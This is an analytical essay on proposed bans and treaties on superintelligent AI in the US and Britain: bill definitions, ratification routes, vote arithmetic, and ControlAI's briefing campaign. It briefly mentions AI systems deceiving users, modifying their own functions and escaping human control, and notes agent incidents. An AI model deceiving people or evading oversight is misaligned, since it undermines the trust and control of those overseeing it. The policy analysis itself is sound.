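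A system would also count as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. As with the similar definition in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, nobody could safely test for this. Sanders and Casar therefore add a ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Testers can look for these abilities before a system is superintelligent. But some current models deceive users, so the new department would have to decide how much deception to allow.

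The bill also has a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the same as in the European Union's AI Act and ten times the ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft.

The pause would last until the new department had written safety rules. After that, companies would submit a plan before developing an advanced system and get final approval before releasing it to the public. A company might never release a model it uses to speed up its own research, so the department would have to control such models mainly when reviewing the plans.

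The department would also have to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes the aim as preventing its development "anywhere in the world". But the American ban and pause would take effect whether or not other countries joined. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

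Several current employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill. Others who worry about superintelligence were more cautious. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach". Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". His proposal would require less of American companies than the bill would, but it would still need China's consent.

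On 2 December, Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency". He plans to reintroduce the bill in the session starting in January, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). He argued that voters are ahead of Congress, and said that 46 of 47 communities that voted on new data centres had chosen to halt or limit them, as Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports. These votes are evidence of opposition to data centres, which people may dislike because of noise, electricity prices or water use, but they don't show that the same voters want a treaty on superintelligence.

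### The British bill

Alex Sobel presented the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links this bill and the American one to growing fears that powerful systems could escape human control.

Sobel's bill defines superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). ControlAI, which wrote the bill, has published a draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, in which the authorities are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police. This draft may differ in places from the version Sobel presented.

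This definition could include a system that is excellent at hacking and poor at everything else, yet leave out one that reasons better than any scientist but has no means of acting against the state. It avoids arguments about what intelligence is, but a court would have to assess how much harm a system could do before the system had caused any. Ordinary hacking software can already "circumvent" the police in some sense, so the definition's scope would depend heavily on what counts as serious damage.

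ControlAI's draft avoids some of these problems by also restricting precursors. The government would have to list four skills: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. Prosecutors would not always have to prove that a developer meant to build superintelligence, because recklessly risking its development would also be a crime. If the developer's work had materially improved one of the four skills, the court would presume that the risk was substantial.

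The draft would also make it a crime to have AI systems do AI research with "material autonomy", meaning that nobody approves the goals and methods before each important stage. Leading developers are moving towards this kind of research, and their staff could face life imprisonment for it in Britain. A company would face a fine of £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

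Inspectors could enter business premises and run a company's AI systems themselves. Even if a developer had broken no rule, the home secretary could order it to stop an activity for up to six months, and renew the order. This power is close to the kill switch that the government has rejected.

The ban would cover work if a substantial part of its technical or organisational steps took place in Britain. Work done entirely abroad would stay legal. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, could not therefore avoid the law just by renting chips in the United States. It could avoid it by moving its researchers abroad, but Britain would then lose both the company and its influence over what the company builds.

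The draft therefore relies on an international agreement to make the ban effective. The home secretary would have to seek a worldwide ban with inspections, enforcement and a way for other states to join. They would also have to arrange a meeting of ministers every six months and report to Parliament every year, with the first report setting out Britain's negotiating aims. Parliament could check whether the government was seeking an agreement but could not make other countries accept one.

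### The government's refusal and the missing debate

The day before Sobel presented his bill, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, described the summer's incidents to Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* (2026). He said that in each case operators had given an agent a task and the agent alone had decided how to do it. The government agreed there was a problem but rejected Sobel's solution. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that ministers considered a ban the wrong approach even after more than 70 MPs and peers had written to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that they were still "exploring" narrower measures on national security.

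Parliament had scheduled the bill's second reading, its first real debate, for Friday 13 November. MPs almost certainly didn't debate it that day, since Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a debate planned for 19 November as the first on that subject in the Commons chamber.

The most likely explanation is ordinary procedure. MPs consider private members' bills on a few Fridays each year, and debate usually ends at 2.30 pm. A clerk then reads out the titles of the remaining bills, and if any MP shouts "Object", the bill has to wait for another Friday. Parallel Parliament's *Friday 11th July 2025* (2025) records MPs delaying a series of bills this way, on subjects from hospices to inflation targets. Such an objection would be weak evidence of what most MPs think of superintelligence, but without help from the government, a bill can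 be blocked repeatedly until the session ends.

In the debate on 19 November, Ben Lake of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru planned to ask for binding rules on the most powerful systems and limits on "runaway machine intelligence". He also wanted Britain to use its G20 presidency to lead international cooperation on AI. Backbench MPs choose the subjects of such debates, and the government doesn't have to act on the result.

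More parliamentarians have backed regulation than a ban. In July Sobel wrote in PoliticsHome that he had joined over 125 parliamentarians who support binding rules on the most powerful AI, far more than signed the letter to Burnham. In September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which he chairs, called for an AI bill, a single regulator and a ban on uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights, according to LBC's *UK 'ill-equipped' to prevent 'serious human rights threats' of AI*.

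Burnham moved closer to these demands on 30 November. When senior MPs questioned him, he read from a letter in which the government's AI Security Institute warned that companies are using AI to build their next models. The transcript is in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Byrne, whose committee had published a report on AI safety two weeks earlier, thought Burnham had taken up many of the report's principles.

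Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four principles: humans should be able to step in when AI goes wrong, developers should report risks and incidents, independent experts should check their work, and AI should benefit the public. None of these would prohibit superintelligence. If the compact is a political commitment, as its name suggests, Burnham won't need Parliament's approval to sign it.

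### How the United States would join a treaty

For a treaty in the US constitutional sense, the president negotiates a text and sends it to the Senate, where the Foreign Relations Committee considers it first. If two-thirds of the senators present approve, the president can ratify it, but doesn't have to. The House of Representatives has no vote on the treaty itself. Congress can tell a president to pursue an agreement, as Sanders and Casar want, but it cannot conduct the negotiations, which presidents have long treated as their own power.

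An executive agreement avoids the Senate's two-thirds vote, but a president acting alone can't create new crimes or spend money that Congress hasn't approved. A 1961 US law also forbids the government to accept militarily significant limits on American armaments unless the Senate approves a treaty or Congress passes a law. Lawyers could argue about whether a general-purpose AI model is an armament, but a rule about weapons that choose their own targets would be hard to exempt from this law.

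The president can also ask both houses to approve an agreement by ordinary law. The United States joined the North American Free Trade Agreement this way, and in 1972 Congress approved a five-year agreement with the Soviet Union on nuclear missiles. This route gives the House a vote and requires fewer Senate votes than a treaty.

Any of these agreements could fail when a new president takes office. Congress tried to prevent this for NATO in December 2023, when it barred presidents from leaving the alliance without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or a new law. It could attach a similar rule to an AI agreement, but no court has decided whether such rules are constitutional.

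Most AI treaties would also need a separate law to carry them out, because inspectors would need a legal right to enter private buildings and courts would need penalties to impose. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress didn't pass the law to carry it out until October 1998. That law also lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. Other governments would worry about a similar clause in an American AI law, since inspecting a data centre that trains frontier models could easily count as such a threat.

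### The votes after the November elections

Democrats won majorities in both houses on 3 November 2026. By 1 December they had at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 in the Senate to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The Democrats' Senate total includes independents, such as Sanders, who caucus with them. The new members take office in January.

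The table shows how many Republican votes each route would need if every Democrat supported it and every member voted.

| Route | House votes needed | Senate votes needed | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | None | 67 | 11 senators |
| Ordinary law that the president signs | 218 | 60 to end debate | 4 senators |
| Law passed over a veto | 290 | 67 | 11 senators and 28–31 representatives |
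| Executive agreement without Congress | None | None | None |

Some recent treaties have won enough Republican votes for the Senate to approve them. Thirteen Republicans voted for New START, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia, in 2010. In 2022, 21 voted for the Kigali Amendment, which added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol. But American manufacturers wanted the amendment because they already made substitutes for HFCs, and New START continued a long series of agreements with Moscow. A treaty that let Chinese inspectors into American data centres would have neither advantage.

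The Democrats would probably not all vote for it either. Some represent states with large technology industries, and others may distrust any agreement with Beijing. For each Democrat who voted against a treaty, its supporters would need one more Republican vote.

A Republican president might win Senate approval for a treaty more easily than a Democratic one. In 1988 the Senate approved Ronald Reagan's treaty with the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles by 93 to 5, partly because few conservatives could accuse Reagan of being soft on Moscow. If Trump negotiated an AI treaty with Xi, many Republicans would have political reasons to support it, and Democrats who have asked for such an agreement would find it hard to oppose. The new Congress therefore matters less to a treaty than whether Trump wants one. Unless he submits one, the Senate would have no AI treaty to vote on before his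 term ends in January 2029.

### Ratification in Britain and China

A British government can ratify a treaty without winning a vote. Under a 2010 law, it normally puts the text before Parliament for 21 sitting days and may ratify if neither house objects. The House of Commons can delay ratification repeatedly by voting against it, but a government with a majority can usually prevent this. Parliament has more influence over the laws needed to carry out the treaty, because a treaty doesn't change British law by itself. A scheme with inspectors and criminal penalties would need an act much like parts of ControlAI's draft.

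The peers and MPs who want a treaty can therefore do little but put pressure on ministers. In January 2026 Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, used a short debate to ask the government about its plans for an international moratorium on superintelligence, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026). Canadian parliamentarians campaigning for a treaty are in a similar position. Canada's government normally puts a treaty before the House of Commons for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, but it does this as a matter of policy, and the House can't veto the treaty.

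In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, a body of about 170 members, decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements. The State Council, China's cabinet, can approve less important ones itself. The Communist Party's leaders control both, so an agreement Xi wanted would face no serious opposition in the legislature. He could also change Chinese law quickly to carry it out.

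Even if China signed an AI treaty, its leaders could wait for the US Senate to act before ratifying it. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and, like the United States, has never ratified it. If an AI treaty required both countries to ratify it before it took effect, just over a third of US senators could keep it from binding China.

### What stands in the way

Opinions on AI divide less along party lines than opinions on climate change do. Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, both oppose new data centres (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). Hawley's testing bill would impose heavier duties on developers than Trump's voluntary accord does. Miotti says ControlAI has shared a draft ban with congressional offices in both parties, but this doesn't show that any of them support it.

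The two parties agree more readily on measures against China. Democrats and Republicans jointly sponsored the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (LegiScan, 2026), which concerns oversight of AI exports to "high-risk actors". Lau and colleagues report that after a security scandal at Nvidia in November, members of both parties pushed for stricter controls on chip sales in the year-end defence bill. Such controls could help a treaty if officials used them to track where chips go. But they also make it harder for a president to offer China chips in return for limits on training.

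A committee can delay a bill or treaty for years without voting on it. Hawley's bill and Sanders's data centre bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, while the AI OVERWATCH Act went to the Banking Committee. A treaty would go to a third committee, Foreign Relations. In the late 1990s that committee's chairman, Jesse Helms, held up the nuclear test ban treaty for about two years.

Democrats will choose the committee chairs from January, but that may not simplify how Congress handles AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, said in October that he might set up a special panel on AI. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming chairs are lobbying against the panel to protect their own powers. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen, who supported a joint committee on AI, lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer on 1 December. Schumer hasn't said whether he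 supports a joint committee.

AI companies and investors also spend heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a political committee that wants light national rules and opposes stricter state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who has since called for limits on superintelligence. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The industry is therefore divided, though neither group was set up to campaign for a treaty.

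It is hard to tell how much this money matters. Candidates who promised to regulate AI did well in November, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But Democrats often gain seats when a Republican is president, so the result doesn't show that voters defeated the industry. Lobbyists may also have more influence over a bill's details, which few voters follow, than over an election. For example, a company that can't stop a bill may still get its own research exempted.

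If a bill got through all this, Trump could veto it. The Los Angeles Times said the Sanders and Casar bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, and the new majorities are still too small to override a veto. Congress could attach a modest measure, such as compulsory incident reports, to a defence or spending bill that he would be reluctant to veto. A permanent ban on superintelligence would be much harder to pass this way, since it would draw attention and he could refuse to sign the bill until Congress removed the ban.

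State legislatures may act sooner. After the elections, Democrats hold 30 governorships and have gained full control of six more states. The US Constitution forbids states to make treaties, but they can require audits and reports from companies that operate within their borders. Trump has tried to discourage such laws, and in December 2025 ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. If the laws survive, companies facing different rules in many states may start to prefer a single national law.

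### What domestic law can do before a treaty exists

A national law can give a government the powers it would need to comply with a treaty. Under ControlAI's draft, British providers of computing power would record who uses their chips and how much, and inspectors could visit without waiting for a treaty. A government that already had such a register could answer another country's questions on the first day of an agreement, instead of spending months, and perhaps another parliamentary session, creating one.

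Domestic rules can also change what companies want, as they did for American CFC producers. AI developers that had to test their models and delay dangerous ones would gain if foreign competitors had to do the same. But they might lobby to repeal the domestic rules, especially if they thought China would never accept similar ones.

Legislators could reduce that risk by making a limit conditional. Congress could require tests and incident reports immediately, but delay a ceiling on training until the president certified that China had adopted an equivalent one and that inspectors could check it. This would address the objection Casar described, that America shouldn't stop alone. It would also give negotiators a specific offer, since Chinese officials would know what they would get in return. However, a president who opposed the ceiling could block it by withholding certification.

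The Kigali Amendment, an international agreement to cut the use of HFCs, is an encouraging example. In December 2020 Congress passed a law to cut American use of these gases, so ratifying the amendment required little new from American companies when the Senate approved it less than two years later. The law would also stay in force if a president left the treaty, unless Congress repealed it. A similar law on AI could keep testing and reporting requirements in place through a change of government, although a hostile president could enforce it weakly.

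A similar domestic law does not guarantee that the Senate will approve a treaty, however. The United Nations convention on disability rights was modelled partly on American law, and supporters told senators that the United States would have to change little to comply. In 2012 the Senate fell five votes short of approving it, after opponents argued that it would threaten American sovereignty and parents' rights. An AI treaty with foreign inspectors would give opponents much more to object to.

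National laws could make a treaty harder to reach if countries chose incompatible rules. Sobel's definition depends on a threat to British authorities, while Sanders and Casar's depends partly on a comparison with human cognition, so British and American police could disagree about whether the same system was legal. Legislators could keep their different definitions but agree on quantities that inspectors can measure, such as training compute, or on a common list of tests. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. These could provide such a list, which lawmakers could cite in their bills without waiting for a treaty.

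## Whether scientists and communicators change legislators' minds

Few legislators know enough about AI to choose between lists of tests, let alone to judge a treaty. García Martínez (2025) reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that about 80–85% of the British parliamentarians whom ControlAI briefed up to May 2025 were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most had used a chatbot only for simple jobs, such as help with a speech, and one staffer told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. An MP usually has three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems. Legislators therefore depend on outsiders to explain AI, but it is much less clear whether those explanations change how they vote.

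### How expertise could reach a vote

A private briefing is the most direct way to try to persuade a legislator. The legislator needs 45 minutes to spare, and the expert needs to avoid jargon and should ask for something specific. Briefings also go out of date. When Chuck Schumer led the Senate in 2023 and 2024, he held three closed briefings for all senators and nine forums on AI. Many of the advances that senators heard about are now obsolete, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*.

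Testimony reaches a whole committee and leaves a public record, but the chair decides whom to invite, and the experts may contradict one another. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article reproduced by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, describes a House roundtable in April 2026 at which Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the AI race might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied that he didn't think AI would kill people, though he wanted the government to fund safety research. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, warned that the country could lose its competitive edge if Congress did not act on national security. A worried member could have left with reasons to slow AI down or to speed it up.

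Assessment reports can carry more authority than a single witness if governments trust their authors and somebody brings the findings to politicians. In a 2025 speech in Munich, Britain's science secretary, Peter Kyle, cited the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, and said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. García Martínez recommends quoting ministers who have said such things, so the report has reached MPs indirectly. It has not yet led to a British law on frontier AI.

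Mass media reach far more people, but a story has to stand out among many others, and the audience has to know what to do about it. Politicians also borrow quotations from the press. In a speech in the Congressional Record, a member of Congress cites a prediction by Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, that AI will take over most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months. Executives' remarks about jobs are easier to use in a speech than technical arguments about alignment.

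Unlike most experts, constituents who contact their representatives have a vote in the district. But a legislator must hear from enough of them to think the subject could matter in an election, and the constituents must ask for something the legislator can do.

### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

The most detailed public figures on private briefings come from ControlAI's campaign in the British Parliament. In its first period, from late 2024 to mid-May 2025, García Martínez briefed over 70 parliamentarians. Just over a third were MPs, about as many were members of the House of Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. One in three of those briefed publicly supported the campaign.

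García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that by February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, 14 of them to staff alone, and that more than 100 parliamentarians had lent their support. She found that meetings differed less by party than she had expected, and that it often mattered more whether a lawmaker had a background in computer science or a child working in technology.

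The supporters signed a short statement. It says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and that superintelligent systems are a danger to national and global security. The supporters ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems.

García Martínez thinks the order of the argument matters. If she begins by claiming that AI could cause extinction, parliamentarians ask her to prove it, and she has no scientific standing. So she first shows them the 2023 statement on extinction risk, whose signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the leading companies. The conversation can then turn to why these people are worried. When parliamentarians suspect the company heads of advertising their products, she answers that Hinton left Google to speak freely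 and that some employees gave up shares worth millions.

She also found that unsolicited emails worked better than she expected, as long as she kept following up, and that parliamentarians often introduced her to others. Her most useful arguments were those a politician could repeat from memory, such as the point that developers grow AI systems instead of writing them line by line. After a parliamentarian interrupted her to ask what they could do about the problem, she began raising practical steps earlier.

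Staffers and MPs told ControlAI at the start that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction", but ControlAI kept the word. The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to recruit. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began recruiting colleagues themselves.

### How much the briefings caused

García Martínez also credits sexualised deepfakes, which made some parliamentarians doubt that existing law was good enough, and the speed of AI development, which made the subject feel urgent. Parliamentarians who agreed to a meeting may also have already been more worried than those who ignored the email, and might have signed without a meeting.

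In an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do the most good with limited resources, lgonza and a co-author compare ControlAI's campaign with eight other British campaigns and rank it among the fastest and cheapest. They are not independent of ControlAI. They disclose that both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff founded and that works with ControlAI. They also disclose that much of their information came from ControlAI, which could comment on a draft.

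They report that 125 parliamentarians had signed by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster. About 48.5% of those who had not supported the campaign before a meeting did so afterwards. If that figure is comparable with the earlier figure of one in three, well over half of the people ControlAI met after May 2025 must have signed. The rise could be due to a better pitch, the growing list of colleagues who had already signed, or a year of alarming news about AI.

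The comparison with other campaigns is also less flattering if one counts only MPs.

| Campaign | Supporters | Time | Conditions at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125, including about 46 MPs | 16 months | Little public awareness, no contacts in Parliament |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the European Union | 87 MPs | 12 months | 61% of the public in favour |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature law | 192 MPs and 54 peers | 5½ years | Climate law already in force |
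| The Big Ask, for a climate change law | 412 MPs | 3½ years | Public already accepted climate change |

The People's Pledge recruited nearly twice as many MPs as ControlAI in less time, though it had a popular cause and famous backers. The assessment counts ControlAI's campaign from December 2024, but García Martínez dates the first briefings to September, which would make the campaign 20 months long. Even so, it is impressive that about three staff persuaded many politicians to endorse an unfamiliar warning.

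Meetings seem to have worked much better than emails. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list have sent more than 10,000 messages to politicians, and lgonza and the co-author estimate that these directly produced five to ten signatures, or one for every 1,000 to 2,000 messages. The messages may also have helped indirectly, since García Martínez thinks they made MPs more willing to meet her. Greenpeace had similar trouble turning public support into political pressure. Although 223,737 voters pledged to vote with the climate in mind, its supporters sent only about 10,000 emails to candidates.

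ControlAI has also had little contact with the ministers who decide policy. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, ministers held at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies, and the number of meetings doesn't show who persuaded whom. But a campaign that mostly reaches backbenchers and peers can meet its own goals without changing what the government does.

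### From a signature to a law

The assessment rates support for ControlAI's statement as a high level of commitment, but the statement calls for much less than a prohibition. It doesn't mention a ban or a treaty, and it asks the government only to do what it has already promised, so a Labour MP can sign it without opposing the party leadership.

Supporters also want different things from the campaign. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads it in the Lords, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would include serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities. She also wants the government to recognise superintelligence as a security threat and introduce guardrails. Someone could want all of this and still vote against an agreement that capped British training runs.

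Fewer legislators sign on as the request gets more demanding. In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to adopt ControlAI's bill, compared with the 93 at Westminster who had signed the milder statement by May. If these were mostly the same people, a large share of those who signed the statement went on to support the bill. But only 11 MPs co-sponsored an amendment in March that would have let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Few amendments have many sponsors, so this doesn't mean that the others opposed it. No supporter has yet had to defy the government in a vote on limiting AI.

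The Big Ask, a climate campaign, shows that MPs' signatures can lead to a law. Signing a parliamentary motion is among the easiest things an MP can do, but after 412 MPs signed the campaign's motion, the government included a climate bill in its programme within 18 months of the campaign's launch, and Parliament passed it in 2008. However, 64% of all MPs had signed, and about 200,000 people had written to them. ControlAI had the support of about 7% of MPs in May. Climate change was also a familiar subject by then, whereas superintelligence is still new to most voters.

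ControlAI has begun the same work abroad. One employee met 100 lawmakers in Canada over about nine months, and committees there then held hearings on superintelligence. In the United States, a slightly larger team briefed 18 members of Congress, as well as staff in more than 90 offices.

### Neil deGrasse Tyson and the general audience

A famous communicator can reach people who don't read a campaign's emails. Neil deGrasse Tyson, an astrophysicist who directs the Hayden Planetarium in New York, called for a treaty on superintelligence at the end of a public debate in March 2026 (transcript in American Museum of Natural History, *2026 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate*, 2026).

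Tyson's six guests disagreed. Nate Soares of MIRI argued that AI companies were heading towards systems that would kill everyone through indifference, and hoped for a treaty by 2030. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, objected that this depended on discoveries nobody had made yet. He thought people could contain a superintelligence, although he expected serious regulation once AI systems began improving themselves. Cynthia Rush, a statistician at Columbia University, found it hard to see how something "still math at the bottom" could become so dangerous, at least soon.

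In his closing remarks, Tyson sided with Soares. He argued that the Cold War powers negotiated once they realised that a nuclear exchange would kill everyone, and that leaders would also negotiate over AI as its dangers became more real. He said they could keep AI for medicine and navigation, but everyone should agree by treaty not to build the branch of AI he called "lethal".

Tyson's argument has the same weakness as the case for prohibition in general. American and Soviet leaders knew what a nuclear weapon would do, whereas Schmidt, who has studied AI policy for years and was on stage with Tyson, did not accept that superintelligence would be uncontrollable. Tyson isn't an AI researcher, so his opinion adds little to the evidence. He told the audience at the start that he and other authors were suing Anthropic for using pirated copies of his books. An opponent would certainly bring up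 the lawsuit, though it doesn't make Tyson wrong.

Tyson's audience also hears other views on his podcast, StarTalk. In the undated episode *AGI, Immortality, & Visions of the Future with Adam Becker*, the science writer Adam Becker calls the singularity "a science fiction story". The singularity is a supposed point at which AI improves itself so fast that it gains almost unlimited power. Becker argues that intelligence isn't a single quantity that a computer can keep increasing, and that trends in computing don't continue forever. Tyson himself ends the episode with a more general call for wisdom and restraint.

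The two positions are compatible, since someone can doubt that the singularity will arrive on schedule and still want a ban on attempts to build superintelligence. But a listener who heard only Becker might conclude that a treaty would prohibit something imaginary. A host who brings on guests with different views gives the public a fairer picture of the debate than a campaigner would, but for the same reason does less to move listeners toward any one position.

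There is no sign so far that Tyson's call changed any legislator's mind. He gave the audience nothing specific to do, and his influence on legislators would be hard to separate from that of everything else they read and heard about AI that year.

### Hinton in the Capitol

At the same debate, Soares complained that AI had "spooked" people in Silicon Valley but not in Washington. Six months later Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work that underlies modern AI, went to Washington to warn people there.

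Bernie Sanders hosted the private briefing at the Capitol on 16 September. According to Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, the other speakers Sanders announced were Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. When asked afterwards how long Congress had to act, Hinton answered "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year", according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). He called the Hugging Face attack a "little Chernobyl" and said developers needed to slow down.

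Sanders had invited both parties, and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, described the event in advance as bipartisan. But the only Republican who came was Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana, according to SBS's *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026), a South Korean report based partly on NBC News. The event was a briefing, not a hearing, so nobody testified under oath or kept a transcript, as HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026) notes. The public knows only what participants told reporters.

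Kennedy's reaction is the most informative because it shows that a conservative senator can accept the warning and still doubt that it will lead to an agreement. He said that even a 1% chance of AI becoming a superior, independent species would be reason to take the danger seriously, but he didn't think Congress was ready to attempt a global solution. It is unclear how much Hinton changed Kennedy's mind, since Kennedy had his own bill to keep AI agents under human control. Another Republican, Rand Paul, blocked Kennedy's attempt to pass it quickly.

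Sanders was already persuaded, having announced his bill to ban superintelligence almost two weeks earlier. SBS attributes the wider revival of talks between the parties to the Hugging Face attack. Those talks involved Senate Republican leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and covered something narrower than Sanders's ban. Cruz described it as legislation on catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", according to Semafor. Hinton may have strengthened the resolve of members who were already worried, but the public evidence doesn't show that he changed anyone's mind.

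### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, reached a much larger audience with his warning about extinction when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. One of his posts received more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, though that count probably includes repeat views by the same people.

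He was a credible witness to what his colleagues believe. He left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, so he would not profit from making the company's technology sound powerful. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Hubinger added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

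Coxon's sincerity doesn't make his forecast accurate, and his claims had limits that were easy to miss. He told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but feared what would happen as competitive pressure grew. He had worked at Anthropic for four months, not the three years stated in the headline of Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026).

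In Britain, the letter to the prime minister came within days of Coxon's resignation, the strongest sign that his warning helped produce political action. But ControlAI had spent two years building the network of parliamentarians who could sign it. In Washington, the loudest responses came from politicians who had already taken a side. Representative Greg Casar called on Congress to hold hearings and pass the ban he had announced with Sanders five days before Coxon resigned. J. B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen complained that lawmakers had still not acted after warnings from several insiders, Common Dreams reported.

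Timing was also an obstacle. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, noted that the Senate was in recess until 14 September and that politicians were preoccupied with other matters. A warning from an insider can stay in the news for a week, but passing a bill requires members to stay interested for months. Groups such as ControlAI matter partly because they remain active after the coverage fades.

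### A before-and-after survey at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) directly measures whether a talk about extinction changes people's minds. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke for 13 minutes at a public event at Harvard about the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 completed the same anonymous survey before and after the event, and the paper analyses their answers.

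Survey respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which exaggerates the effect because people chose among seven ranges, and the median moved from the middle of one to the middle of the next. Agreement that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

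Newcomers moved most.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Of the 35 people who changed their estimate, 29 raised it. If each had been equally likely to raise or lower it, 29 or more would have raised it in only about one in 17,000 such events, so the rise was almost certainly not a coincidence. The fall among experts may well have been a coincidence, because it comes from only two people, and two people moving at random would both move down a quarter of the time.

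The bigger problem is that it is hard to tell what caused the rise, because Kestin and Soares had no control group, such as people who attended a different talk and answered the same questions. Some attendees may have given a higher answer because they had just spent an hour with a speaker who hoped they would. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and was already far more worried than most AI researchers, who gave a median of 5% to a similar question in a 2023 survey. Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study, so someone else should repeat it.

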